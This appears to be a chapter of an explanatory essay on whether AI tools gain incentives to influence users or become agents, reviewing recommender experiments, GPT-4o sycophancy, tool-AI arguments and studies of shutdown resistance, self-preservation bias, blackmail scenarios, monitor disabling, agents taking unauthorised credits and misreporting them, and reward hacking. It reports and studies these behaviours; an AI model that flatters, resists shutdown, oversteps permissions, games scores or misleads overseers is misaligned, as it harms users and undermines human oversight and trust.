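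The long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same choices by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender got 1.99 and the long-term one got −0.08, so its users were enthusiastically consuming things that would have been worthless to them at the start. When they added a penalty for moving tastes away from where they began or where they would have drifted under random recommendations, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by original tastes rose to 6.21.

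These results show that reinforcement learning can produce a system that acts on the incentive when tastes are easy to change and changing them increases reward. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose such a setting, and they acknowledge that real users are more complicated and that not every real system will act on the incentive. The short-sighted recommender also shows that a system can have an effect without having an incentive to cause it. Future tastes played no part in its objective, but it changed them anyway, much as the delivery robot crushed flowers on its way across the garden.

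Researchers have since observed effects on real users. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of the social network X to either the algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts, or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they already followed. The users stayed on their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

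Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president favourably. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other side did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had started with it on.

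Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry partly by users following accounts that the algorithm suggested. In the group that switched it on, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People generally keep following such accounts after the algorithm is switched off, so its influence lasts. This could also explain why an earlier experiment, which switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, found no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed react differently from those who accept the default.

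The experiment shows that a feed can change its users' opinions and the choices that later determine what they see, but not that the algorithm changed opinions because this produced more engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, and a system that simply promoted popular posts could have had the same political effect. X's owners might also have preferred some kinds of content. To find an incentive, researchers would need to know what the system was rewarded for and over what period.

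A second field experiment shows how easily people could mistake learning for manipulation. To get its users to go to bed, a short-video platform promoted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told them to rest. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that late-night use rose by 14.75% among users who received the campaign, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

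Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It had rarely shown them any, so it had little data that could correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity videos. On this account, the system discovered an existing taste rather than creating one. That is much less worrying than the feud videos in the earlier example, though the users still lost sleep. A rise in clicks can't show by itself that a recommender has changed what people like, because clicks would also rise if it had discovered something they already liked.

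### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can gain from influencing people even if their tastes stay the same. If its training includes users' ratings, its reward depends partly on whether users approve of its replies. An honest answer that disappoints the user may then earn less reward than a flattering one. Comparing the chatbot to a calculator assumes that it has no stake in how people react, and that assumption fails here. Reinforcement learning on approval adjusts the chatbot towards replies that people like, whereas a calculator's maker doesn't change the arithmetic when customers dislike the results.

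On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, strikingly sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

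The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could make the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI did not publish a test that changed only the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed.

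The release process had a similar weakness. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an experiment liked it. OpenAI released the update largely because of those positive results. Users' approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, so the final check favoured the same fault as the training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training techniques and its standing instructions to the model, and to give users more ways to test new versions.

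The problem extended beyond that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

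They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people on the effects of such answers. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a more candid chatbot. After eight turns, those who had talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people nevertheless rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the models that gave them more, and were keener to use those models again.

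These preferences matter more for incentives than the first result does, because they show that flattery would earn a higher score under an objective that rewards approval or repeat visits, and that companies have a commercial reason to tolerate it. They don't show that approval training caused the behaviour in all 11 models. A model might also have learned agreeable habits from its pretraining text, which includes plenty of polite customer service. Developers could separate these two causes by comparing the same model before and after they add approval to its training.

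Measurements also depend heavily on what researchers count. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check such things as whether Claude was willing to push back and kept its praise in proportion. It found sycophantic behaviour in only 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The 9% is not comparable with the 51% from Cheng and colleagues, because Anthropic sampled ordinary requests for guidance, while Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers had already lost a vote. Researchers also disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

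The GPT-4o case still comes closer than the recommender experiments to connecting an incentive with a disposition. The objective gave more weight to approval, and the resulting model flattered users more. But flattering someone for a thumbs-up is a small, immediate form of influence. It doesn't require the model to plan ahead or to care what the user believes after the conversation ends.

### Plans and the people who follow them

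A planner can match the calculator on all four points and still be dangerous. Suppose someone asks for the cheapest way to rid a region of mosquitoes, and the program finds a pesticide that eliminates them but destroys the fishing industry ten years later. The user never asked it to protect fishing, and the program has no stake in the outcome. Nick Bostrom made the general point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently powerful search may find solutions that meet the stated criterion in ways its users never imagined and would not want. The danger grows with capability, because more capable programs search further beyond the options a person would have considered and checked.

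This danger comes from following the program's advice, and it can arise even if the program has no incentives of its own. Bostrom also described a problem that could arise during the search itself. A sophisticated search program has to manage its own work, for example by deciding which ideas to pursue first, and a good way to solve a hard problem might begin with getting more computing power. A program that did this would resemble an agent while it was still looking for an answer. But it could do this only if its designers had given it some way to obtain more computers, since on a fixed machine it could only decide how to divide its computing time.

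Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* criticized Karnofsky's own design, mock code that ranks possible actions and reports the best. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to write four of its parts: those that understand what the user wants, predict consequences, find good plans without checking every possibility, and explain the chosen plan.

The search is harder than the mock code makes it look. Anyone can work out what a sequence of moves does to a Rubik's Cube, but Yudkowsky notes that researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. For broader problems, a planner would have to settle for a good answer rather than the best one, and which answer it found would depend on its search method as well as the user's goal. This weakens the comparison with a spreadsheet that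 finds the largest number in a column, but it doesn't yet give the planner any reason to influence its user.

A system that only gives answers could acquire a reason to act on the world if it also has to explain them. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might be unable to check for themselves that the protein would fold as promised. Yudkowsky expects that after taking a dozen such answers on trust, people would want to make being understood part of the planner's goal. They might have it choose the explanation that makes the user's beliefs match reality as closely as possible. But a program can also improve that match by changing reality to fit the beliefs.

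In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks a planner for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner replies that the patient will soon die, whatever anyone does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease for free, and as in the bank run, the prediction comes true because it was believed. Giving the planner a different goal for its explanations creates other problems. It may tell the user something false to bring about a good outcome, or recommend drugs if its goal is a happy user.

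Karnofsky's program, as written, has no incentive to manipulate the reader, because it never predicts what will happen when someone reads the printout and its score doesn't depend on the reader's reaction. Yudkowsky's examples require a program that is also designed to choose its words by their predicted effect on the reader. Engineers could avoid this by having a separate program describe the plan and checking the description only against the plan itself. Yudkowsky is right that "report the best action" hides a hard problem, and that some natural solutions to it would create an incentive to manipulate, but his argument does not show that every solution would.

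Stuart Armstrong made a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. A planner should make the best use of its owner's resources, and one of the most valuable of these is the planner itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan a very intelligent tool could suggest may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan could do this without stating it openly, either as a side effect of a complicated project or through an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

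One reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on, just as Google Maps, when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give directions to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not prevent the plan from turning the tool into an agent. Another reader thought that discussing undefined future systems could not show much. Armstrong replied that it would be easy to construct a toy case in which the tool's best plan is to become an agent, but agreed that the real question was how far such a case generalises.

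The word "want" in Armstrong's title overstates his argument. The planner recommends making it an agent because that option ranks first, just as it might recommend buying a faster lorry. If the owner refuses, the planner loses nothing, because it has already finished its job of ranking the plans. Armstrong does say that the tool might be motivated to hide this part of the plan, depending on how its programmers have set its preferences. His argument still serves as a warning that the owner may get sincere, well-reasoned advice to give the program more control.

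Training can make an AI planner less like a calculator. Suppose a planner for a delivery firm has found a reorganisation that would save 30 minutes on each delivery but eliminate some drivers' jobs. Managers adopt the plan half of the time if the planner's report mentions the job losses, and 90% of the time if it doesn't.

| What the planner earns reward for | Full report | Job losses left out |
|---|---|---|
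| Minutes the plan would save if adopted | 30 | 30 |
| Minutes the firm saves in practice, on average | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

If the developers reward the planner for the quality of the plan, it gains nothing by leaving out the job losses. If they reward it for what the firm saves in practice, its score depends on the managers' decision, so it has an incentive to mislead them. It would also have an incentive to recommend that the firm carry out its plans automatically, since that would raise adoption to 100% and its average reward to 30. Armstrong's title would then be almost literally true of the objective, even though the planner can still only print text.

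## Do language models act on goals nobody gave them?

A language model is a file of numbers. A program calls the model by sending it text, which starts a calculation that stops when the reply is complete. Even the most capable model therefore can't make plans between calls, and anything it does unasked has to happen during a call that other software has started.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied what models do when nobody gives them a task. A scaffold called the model again each time it finished and passed its last reply back to it as a private note. The model could save memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run code or change anything outside the scaffold. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run.

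In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. In one, OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies, worked out a routing algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a warning scent, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the steps and found four bugs. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself and recorded that the prediction had failed. In the other seven runs, the model wrote philosophy, mostly about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time, and Grok 4 did each of the three once.

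Much of the initiative came from the set-up. The loop restarted the models, and Szeider told each one in the system prompt that it was "an autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and must "proactively choose what to explore", so a model that began exploring was following instructions. When Gemini asked the operator about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. The models supplied the content, since the prompt mentioned neither ants nor philosophy. Szeider thinks it probably reflects their training data and design rather than genuine self-awareness. Running the same loop with only "there is no task" as the prompt would show how much of the activity came from the request to explore.

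No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. This is evidence against the idea that models have an urge to survive that appears whenever they are free to act on it, but it is weak evidence because each run was short and the agents had almost no means of acting on such an urge. For companies that leave agents running, the practical lesson is that an agent whose loop keeps calling it after the work is finished may well find something else to do, and what it does will depend on the model.

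### What models say they would do

Instrumental convergence makes predictions only about agents that have a goal. In most tests, researchers therefore give the model a task and check whether it tries to avoid shutdown, gain resources or deceive people along the way. Yufei He and colleagues built one such test, InstrumentalEval, in 2025 to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deceiving people. The model writes what it would do, and another model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour.

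Some of the scenarios come close to asking for deception. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reprints one in which the model is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt. The model is asked for its plans, including steps "that humans may not immediately notice". In another scenario, the model is told that its boss will be angry about a delay and may replace it, and is then asked for a progress report. A model that answers deceptively may be pursuing the goal, or it may be giving the answer that the prompt seems to call for.

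Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much wording matters by adding a short instruction to the end of each scenario. One version stressed finishing the job without interruption and keeping control of the resources it needed. The other forbade deception, copying and resistance to shutdown. Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, gave instrumental answers 81.7% of the time with the first instruction and 2.8% with the second. The same model before instruction training changed much less, from 60.0% to 25.4%, probably because it was worse at following instructions.

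A fixed drive to survive should not vary this much with a few words of instruction. But both conditions steered the model, so the comparison doesn't show what it does by default, and a malicious user could steer it as easily as a careful one. Hoscilowicz also reports that, under the restraining instruction, the larger of two instruction-trained models gave slightly fewer instrumental answers than the smaller (2.8% against 4.2%), a difference of one scenario.

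In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested models for self-preservation without asking them about survival, since companies train models to deny wanting it. They showed a model the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one slightly better candidate to replace it. The model had to recommend keeping or replacing the current system, once while playing that system and once while playing the candidate. A model that judged only by the scores would give the same answer both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended whichever system it was playing both times.

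Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, casting each model as both the current system and the candidate to replace it. Thirteen models sided with themselves in both roles more than 40% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 61.3% of scenarios, compared with 20.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1, and 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random choices would produce a rate of 25%, but they would make a model side against itself in both roles equally often, which Migliarini and colleagues say almost never happened. As the current system, models often brought up switching costs that nobody had mentioned, then dismissed these costs when playing the candidate. When the models judged the scenarios as neutral outsiders, their verdicts mostly matched those they gave as the candidate, which suggests that the bias came mainly from playing the system that faced replacement.

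Part of the explanation may be that the models were playing an assigned role. Telling Qwen3-30B Instruct to put the company's interests above its own lowered its rate of bias from 76.6% to 48.3%, and telling it to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32.1%. Role-playing doesn't easily explain the bias that remained after an instruction that directly contradicted it, although poor instruction-following might.

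The test also doesn't examine instrumental convergence, because the model has no unfinished task that staying in use would help it complete. It measures a model's bias towards its own side. A low bias score doesn't always indicate good judgement, either. When Migliarini and colleagues used the models' real names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with worse results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger results.

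### What agents do when they have tools

A model's answers to written scenarios are weak evidence of how it would act. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents seven ordinary jobs on a working computer with files, company policies, logs and command-line tools. Each job had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service will slow down because its team is running out of budget. The agent can scale the service back or request an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent must submit its analyses before the machine it is using goes out of service, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls.

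A program checked the state of the computer after each run, so the result didn't depend on how a judge read the agent's words. Ten models each did seven jobs in eight versions, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of these, and three of the jobs accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

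The eight versions help to explain why the agents took the shortcut. Converted from percentages into counts, the results are:

| Version of the job | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut; official route works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
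| Rules allow the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut; official route blocked | 37 |

When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped with the job and once if it didn't, so they were not collecting credits or defending machines for its own sake. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the count from 4 to 37, while telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. Instrumental reasoning about an assigned task would produce this pattern. The total of 86 cases also overstates how often agents broke a rule, because 18 of them come from versions in which the shortcut was allowed.

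From the records of the runs, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts towards completing the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that stated the limit. When the budget job had no permitted solution, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort out the transfer later. Faced with the same obstacle, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

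Some agents also described their work falsely. For instance, Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", which could be deception or a careless summary. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against users.

In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated the three worst jobs with the official route blocked and took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. In the original set-up, an agent that followed the rules could not succeed. Many workplaces have the same flaw, which is much easier to fix than a drive for power would be.

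These were short jobs on simulated systems, with only three runs of each combination, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such things happen in real offices. The models may also have suspected a test without writing it down, though they clearly mentioned the possibility in only 11 of the 1,680 records. A separate experiment by Mia Hopman, Elstner and colleagues had similar results. They placed agents in four realistic settings where the agents could secretly protect themselves, gather resources or guard their goals. The agents almost never did so, except for Gemini 3 Pro, which did so at a rate of 3% in one setting. Prompts designed to encourage agency and goal-seeking could raise the rates sharply, but prompts taken from real products rarely did.

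### Is training on rewards the cause?

Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of language models acting on goals nobody gave them. Chin reports a possible explanation from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Training on mathematics and programming mostly rewards the right final answer, so a model might learn to get around obstacles, including instructions.

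Alparslan and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. After pretraining, the developers trained it on example replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 InstrumentalEval scenarios to 16 of these copies. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 1, and scores of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. The table shows some of the results.

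| Point in training | Instrumental answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example replies | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After paired replies | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 28–50% |
| Step 175 | 34.2% | 24–45% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22–43% |
| Step 1,050 | 18.4% | 11–28% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

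Alparslan and colleagues conclude that instrumental answers became more common early in reinforcement learning and then fell below the starting level. The early rise is doubtful. Most of it happened before reinforcement learning began, while the model was learning from paired replies. The peak at step 200 is a single measurement, only six scenarios above the level at which reinforcement learning started, and the neighbouring measurements are much lower. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers, its scores matched GPT-4o's on only 55% of those from step 200, little better than chance.

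The later fall is more convincing because it continues over many copies, and the two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers. Between the example replies and the final model, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental answers and three started. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.015 for this drop and the main text gives 0.009 for the same test, but under either value a drop this large would be unlikely by chance alone. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues tested that model only at the start and end of its training, so nobody knows whether the rate rose in between.

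The wording of the scenarios doesn't seem to explain the fall. Alparslan and colleagues labelled each scenario by whether it used harmful language, appealed to a good cause or presented people as obstacles, and these labels accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. When they removed the pattern associated with harmful language, the difference between the two ends didn't change. Their 1,024-token limit on answers could matter more. If later copies reasoned for longer before saying what they would do, the limit would have cut off more of their plans and lowered their scores.

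If the fall is real, incentives could explain it. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns the same reward whether or not the model would resist a shutdown, so the training doesn't reinforce resistance. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the training may also narrow the model's replies towards the kind of reasoning that solved problems. They can't tell whether the underlying tendency weakened or the model expressed it less often.

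Migliarini and colleagues also found less bias in a model with more training of this kind. Qwen3-30B Thinking, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, had a self-preservation rate of 33.2%, compared with 76.6% for the Instruct version. But the cause could be the reasoning itself rather than the training that produced it. Qwen3-8B had a rate of 41.6% when it reasoned before answering and 85.6% when the same model answered with reasoning switched off. Longer reasoning may help a model compare the systems fairly, or it may help it notice that it is being tested.

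A model can also learn to argue for its own survival without any reward. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on example replies in which an AI system explains why its continued operation matters. In one example, the system answers the question "Are you alive?" by saying that it isn't alive biologically but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The trained models also argued against being replaced in conversations of up to eight turns across 36 new scenarios. In one conversation, which a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model clearly argued for its own survival but did not refuse an order or deceive anyone.

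Reinforcement learning teaches models unwanted behaviour when that behaviour earns a reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this with four games that each contained a loophole. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Some behaved safely only when the situation looked like a test, and some overstated how sure they were of their answers. Others copied text to raise an automatic score, or changed a score that the game had left unprotected.

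Ordinary measurements could easily miss these habits, because performance on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or improved. The habits carried over to other situations only to a limited extent. They also spread to other models that learned from the first model's answers. In several cases, a habit was harder to remove if the model had learned it from rewards rather than from examples.

The two sets of results are consistent. A model that earned reward by changing its own score learned to change scores, while OLMo-3 earned nothing by avoiding shutdown and didn't learn to value it. Neither experiment covers the case that worries people most, in which a company trains agents on jobs lasting hours or days and interruptions reduce their reward. Staying on would then help an agent earn reward, as it did for the ten-step system that could disable its switch. Testing this would require saved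 copies of models from such training, with and without interruptions.

### Role-play, leading prompts and unclear instructions

Researchers often set up dramatic situations because the behaviour they are looking for is rare. This makes the results harder to interpret, since the model may be writing what the situation suggests. The main test prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) allows only two choices and then asks for the model's "true inner thoughts that will not be known by anyone". Language models are trained on many stories in which hidden thoughts are darker than spoken ones, and asking for a hidden thought encourages the model to invent one.

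*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) tested whether context changes how models talk about being shut down. Twelve models were told about a coming shutdown, either plainly, after a fictional history of the model's reasoning, or after a reminder that the model has no self or goals. The fictional history increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of the 12 models, and the reminder reduced it in most. The paper concludes that the models were recombining what people have written about survival. But the experiment had only ten trials per condition, scored automatically, and it shows only that context can produce such talk. It doesn't rule out a real preference for staying on, because a model with that preference might also change its language after being told it has no self or goals.

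The models could plausibly have been role-playing in Anthropic's best-known experiment of this kind, a 2025 study that Chin describes. Sixteen models worked in the email system of a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Several threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, so the scenario led towards blackmail, much like the plot of a thriller.

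Anthropic later found that training Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered its blackmail rate in a test from 65% to 19%. This drop would be expected if the blackmail were imitation, though the explanations of principles could also have contributed. But Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation in its reasoning as real rather than as a test. A model that was knowingly acting in a story should have attempted blackmail more often when it treated the situation as a test.

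Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models for deception, found a similar mixture with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Chin reports that when the researchers strongly instructed o1 to pursue its goal, it tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests. Without that instruction, it still sometimes did so, but in less than 1% of tests.

Models sometimes protect other models too, which is hard to explain as a means of finishing their own work. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models acting to preserve one another, and doing so more when they knew that other models existed. The researchers suggested that the models may be copying a human instinct to protect loved ones and strangers, or a general reluctance to harm other agents. If so, some of what looks like instrumental reasoning about survival may also have come from human writing.

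Instructions can also conflict in ordinary situations. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave 13 models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. In more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to finish the task. A person might do the same if their manager asked for a report by noon, they saw a building notice that the power would go off at eleven, and they hadn't been told which mattered more.

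Wording also had a large effect. Chin reports that in Palisade's early trials, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite later work that explains much of the resistance by ambiguous instructions. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because Schlatter and colleagues found that some models still interfered up to 97% of the time after an explicit instruction not to. The models were also less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most important rules there.

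People who blame unclear instructions and people who blame instrumental convergence are often describing the same event, in which a model interfered with a shutdown that would have prevented it from reaching a goal it took from its prompt. They disagree about how far this behaviour generalises. If the goal lasts only as long as the prompt, clearer rules about priorities may be enough to fix most cases. If training has given the model a goal that it carries from one prompt to the next, those rules would have to outweigh it. The shutdown experiments can't settle this, because the models always had a task to finish. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, which could reflect an attachment to existing or simply a response to a more dramatic story.

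In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. None of the studies did well on matching the conditions of real use. They also acknowledge that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Better evidence may be hard to get, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system would escape human control could be too dangerous to run.

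### Agents at work

Some evidence comes from outside planned experiments. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident involving OpenClaw, a scaffold that gives a personal agent wide permissions and many tools. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer, which Anthropic interprets as an attempt to force the volunteer to reconsider. The attack makes sense as a way to get the change accepted, but without seeing its owner's instructions, outsiders can't tell how much of the idea came from the model.

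Planned experiments leave less doubt about what the agents were told. Some agents took another team's credits in tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, and some interfered with a shutdown in tests by Schlatter and colleagues, even when explicit rules forbade it. These cases show that AI agents don't always do only what their operators intended, and the danger is that an agent may pursue its assigned task by means nobody told it to use. They don't show that an idle model will start something by itself, because someone had already started these agents and given them tools and a task.

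## Why do people keep turning tools into agents?

People start agents and give them tools because an agent finishes more of the job. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this will keep happening. "Want" is figurative, since the incentive belongs to the companies that build AI systems and the people who use them. (Armstrong's similarly titled argument was about the plans a tool might recommend.) Branwen thinks agents will outcompete tools because they are worth more money and end up more intelligent.

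### What a reviewer costs

The economic argument begins with the premise that customers pay for results. Drivers, for example, want to arrive, preferably without driving, rather than just get good directions. People are slow, and a tool still needs a person to finish the job.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the delay matters. If human review takes a share h of the time a job needs, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

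1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. In Branwen's example, a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, so the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good the program gets. Here is the same arithmetic for a job that takes ten hours, five for the machine and five for the reviewer.

| Machine's part | Hours with review | Hours without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
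|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 | 5 | 2 times |
| 2 times faster | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.5 | 0.5 | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 5.05 | 0.05 | 101 times |

The last column shows why the pressure grows. The reviewer works no faster than before, so companies give up more by keeping the reviewer each time the machine improves. Branwen expects companies will eventually accept a program that is worse than the person in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

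The calculation covers the time for a single job. A trading firm can't avoid the delay from human review, because a price that is right now may be wrong in a second. A software company can hire five reviewers to check five jobs at once, which raises output although each job takes as long as before, or it can check only a sample. So the pressure to turn tools into agents is strongest where speed itself earns money, and elsewhere it comes mostly from reviewers' wages.

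Reviewers can also stop being useful. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Players could see when the human had become a liability because every chess game has a result. A firm gets no such regular feedback on a person who checks contracts and prevents one disaster a decade, so it could easily remove that person too early.

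YouTube made a related change to its recommender, which had chosen videos by predicting what a user would watch next. The company moved it to a reinforcement learning method that took account of the later effects of each recommendation. Branwen quotes the work's lead author, who called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The recommender could still only show videos, but its new objective included the influence on users that researchers had worried about.

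Branwen doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example, is a pure tool, and calls it a "secret agent". Branwen says Google is "doubtless" testing different versions on users and keeping those that get more use. Drivers who follow the directions also change the traffic that the program measures next. The claim about testing is a guess, and the part that calculates routes could still be a pure tool, as Karnofsky thought. If the guess is right, Google does the selecting outside the program, much as selection took place among the copies in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

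### Does choosing make a system more intelligent?

Branwen puts more weight on the second argument. A system that can act can also choose what to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run, so it should learn faster than one that takes whatever data it gets.

Suppose a system has to find the melting point of an alloy, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. Each measurement shows only whether a sample melted at a given temperature. If the system measures at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand measurements. If it can choose the temperatures, it can try 500 degrees, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, so it needs only ten. Branwen cites theoretical results of this kind on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it would learn most from, but they come from toy problems. For a more ordinary kind of experimental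 design, Branwen mentions gains of 50% or more, which are useful but far smaller than a hundredfold.

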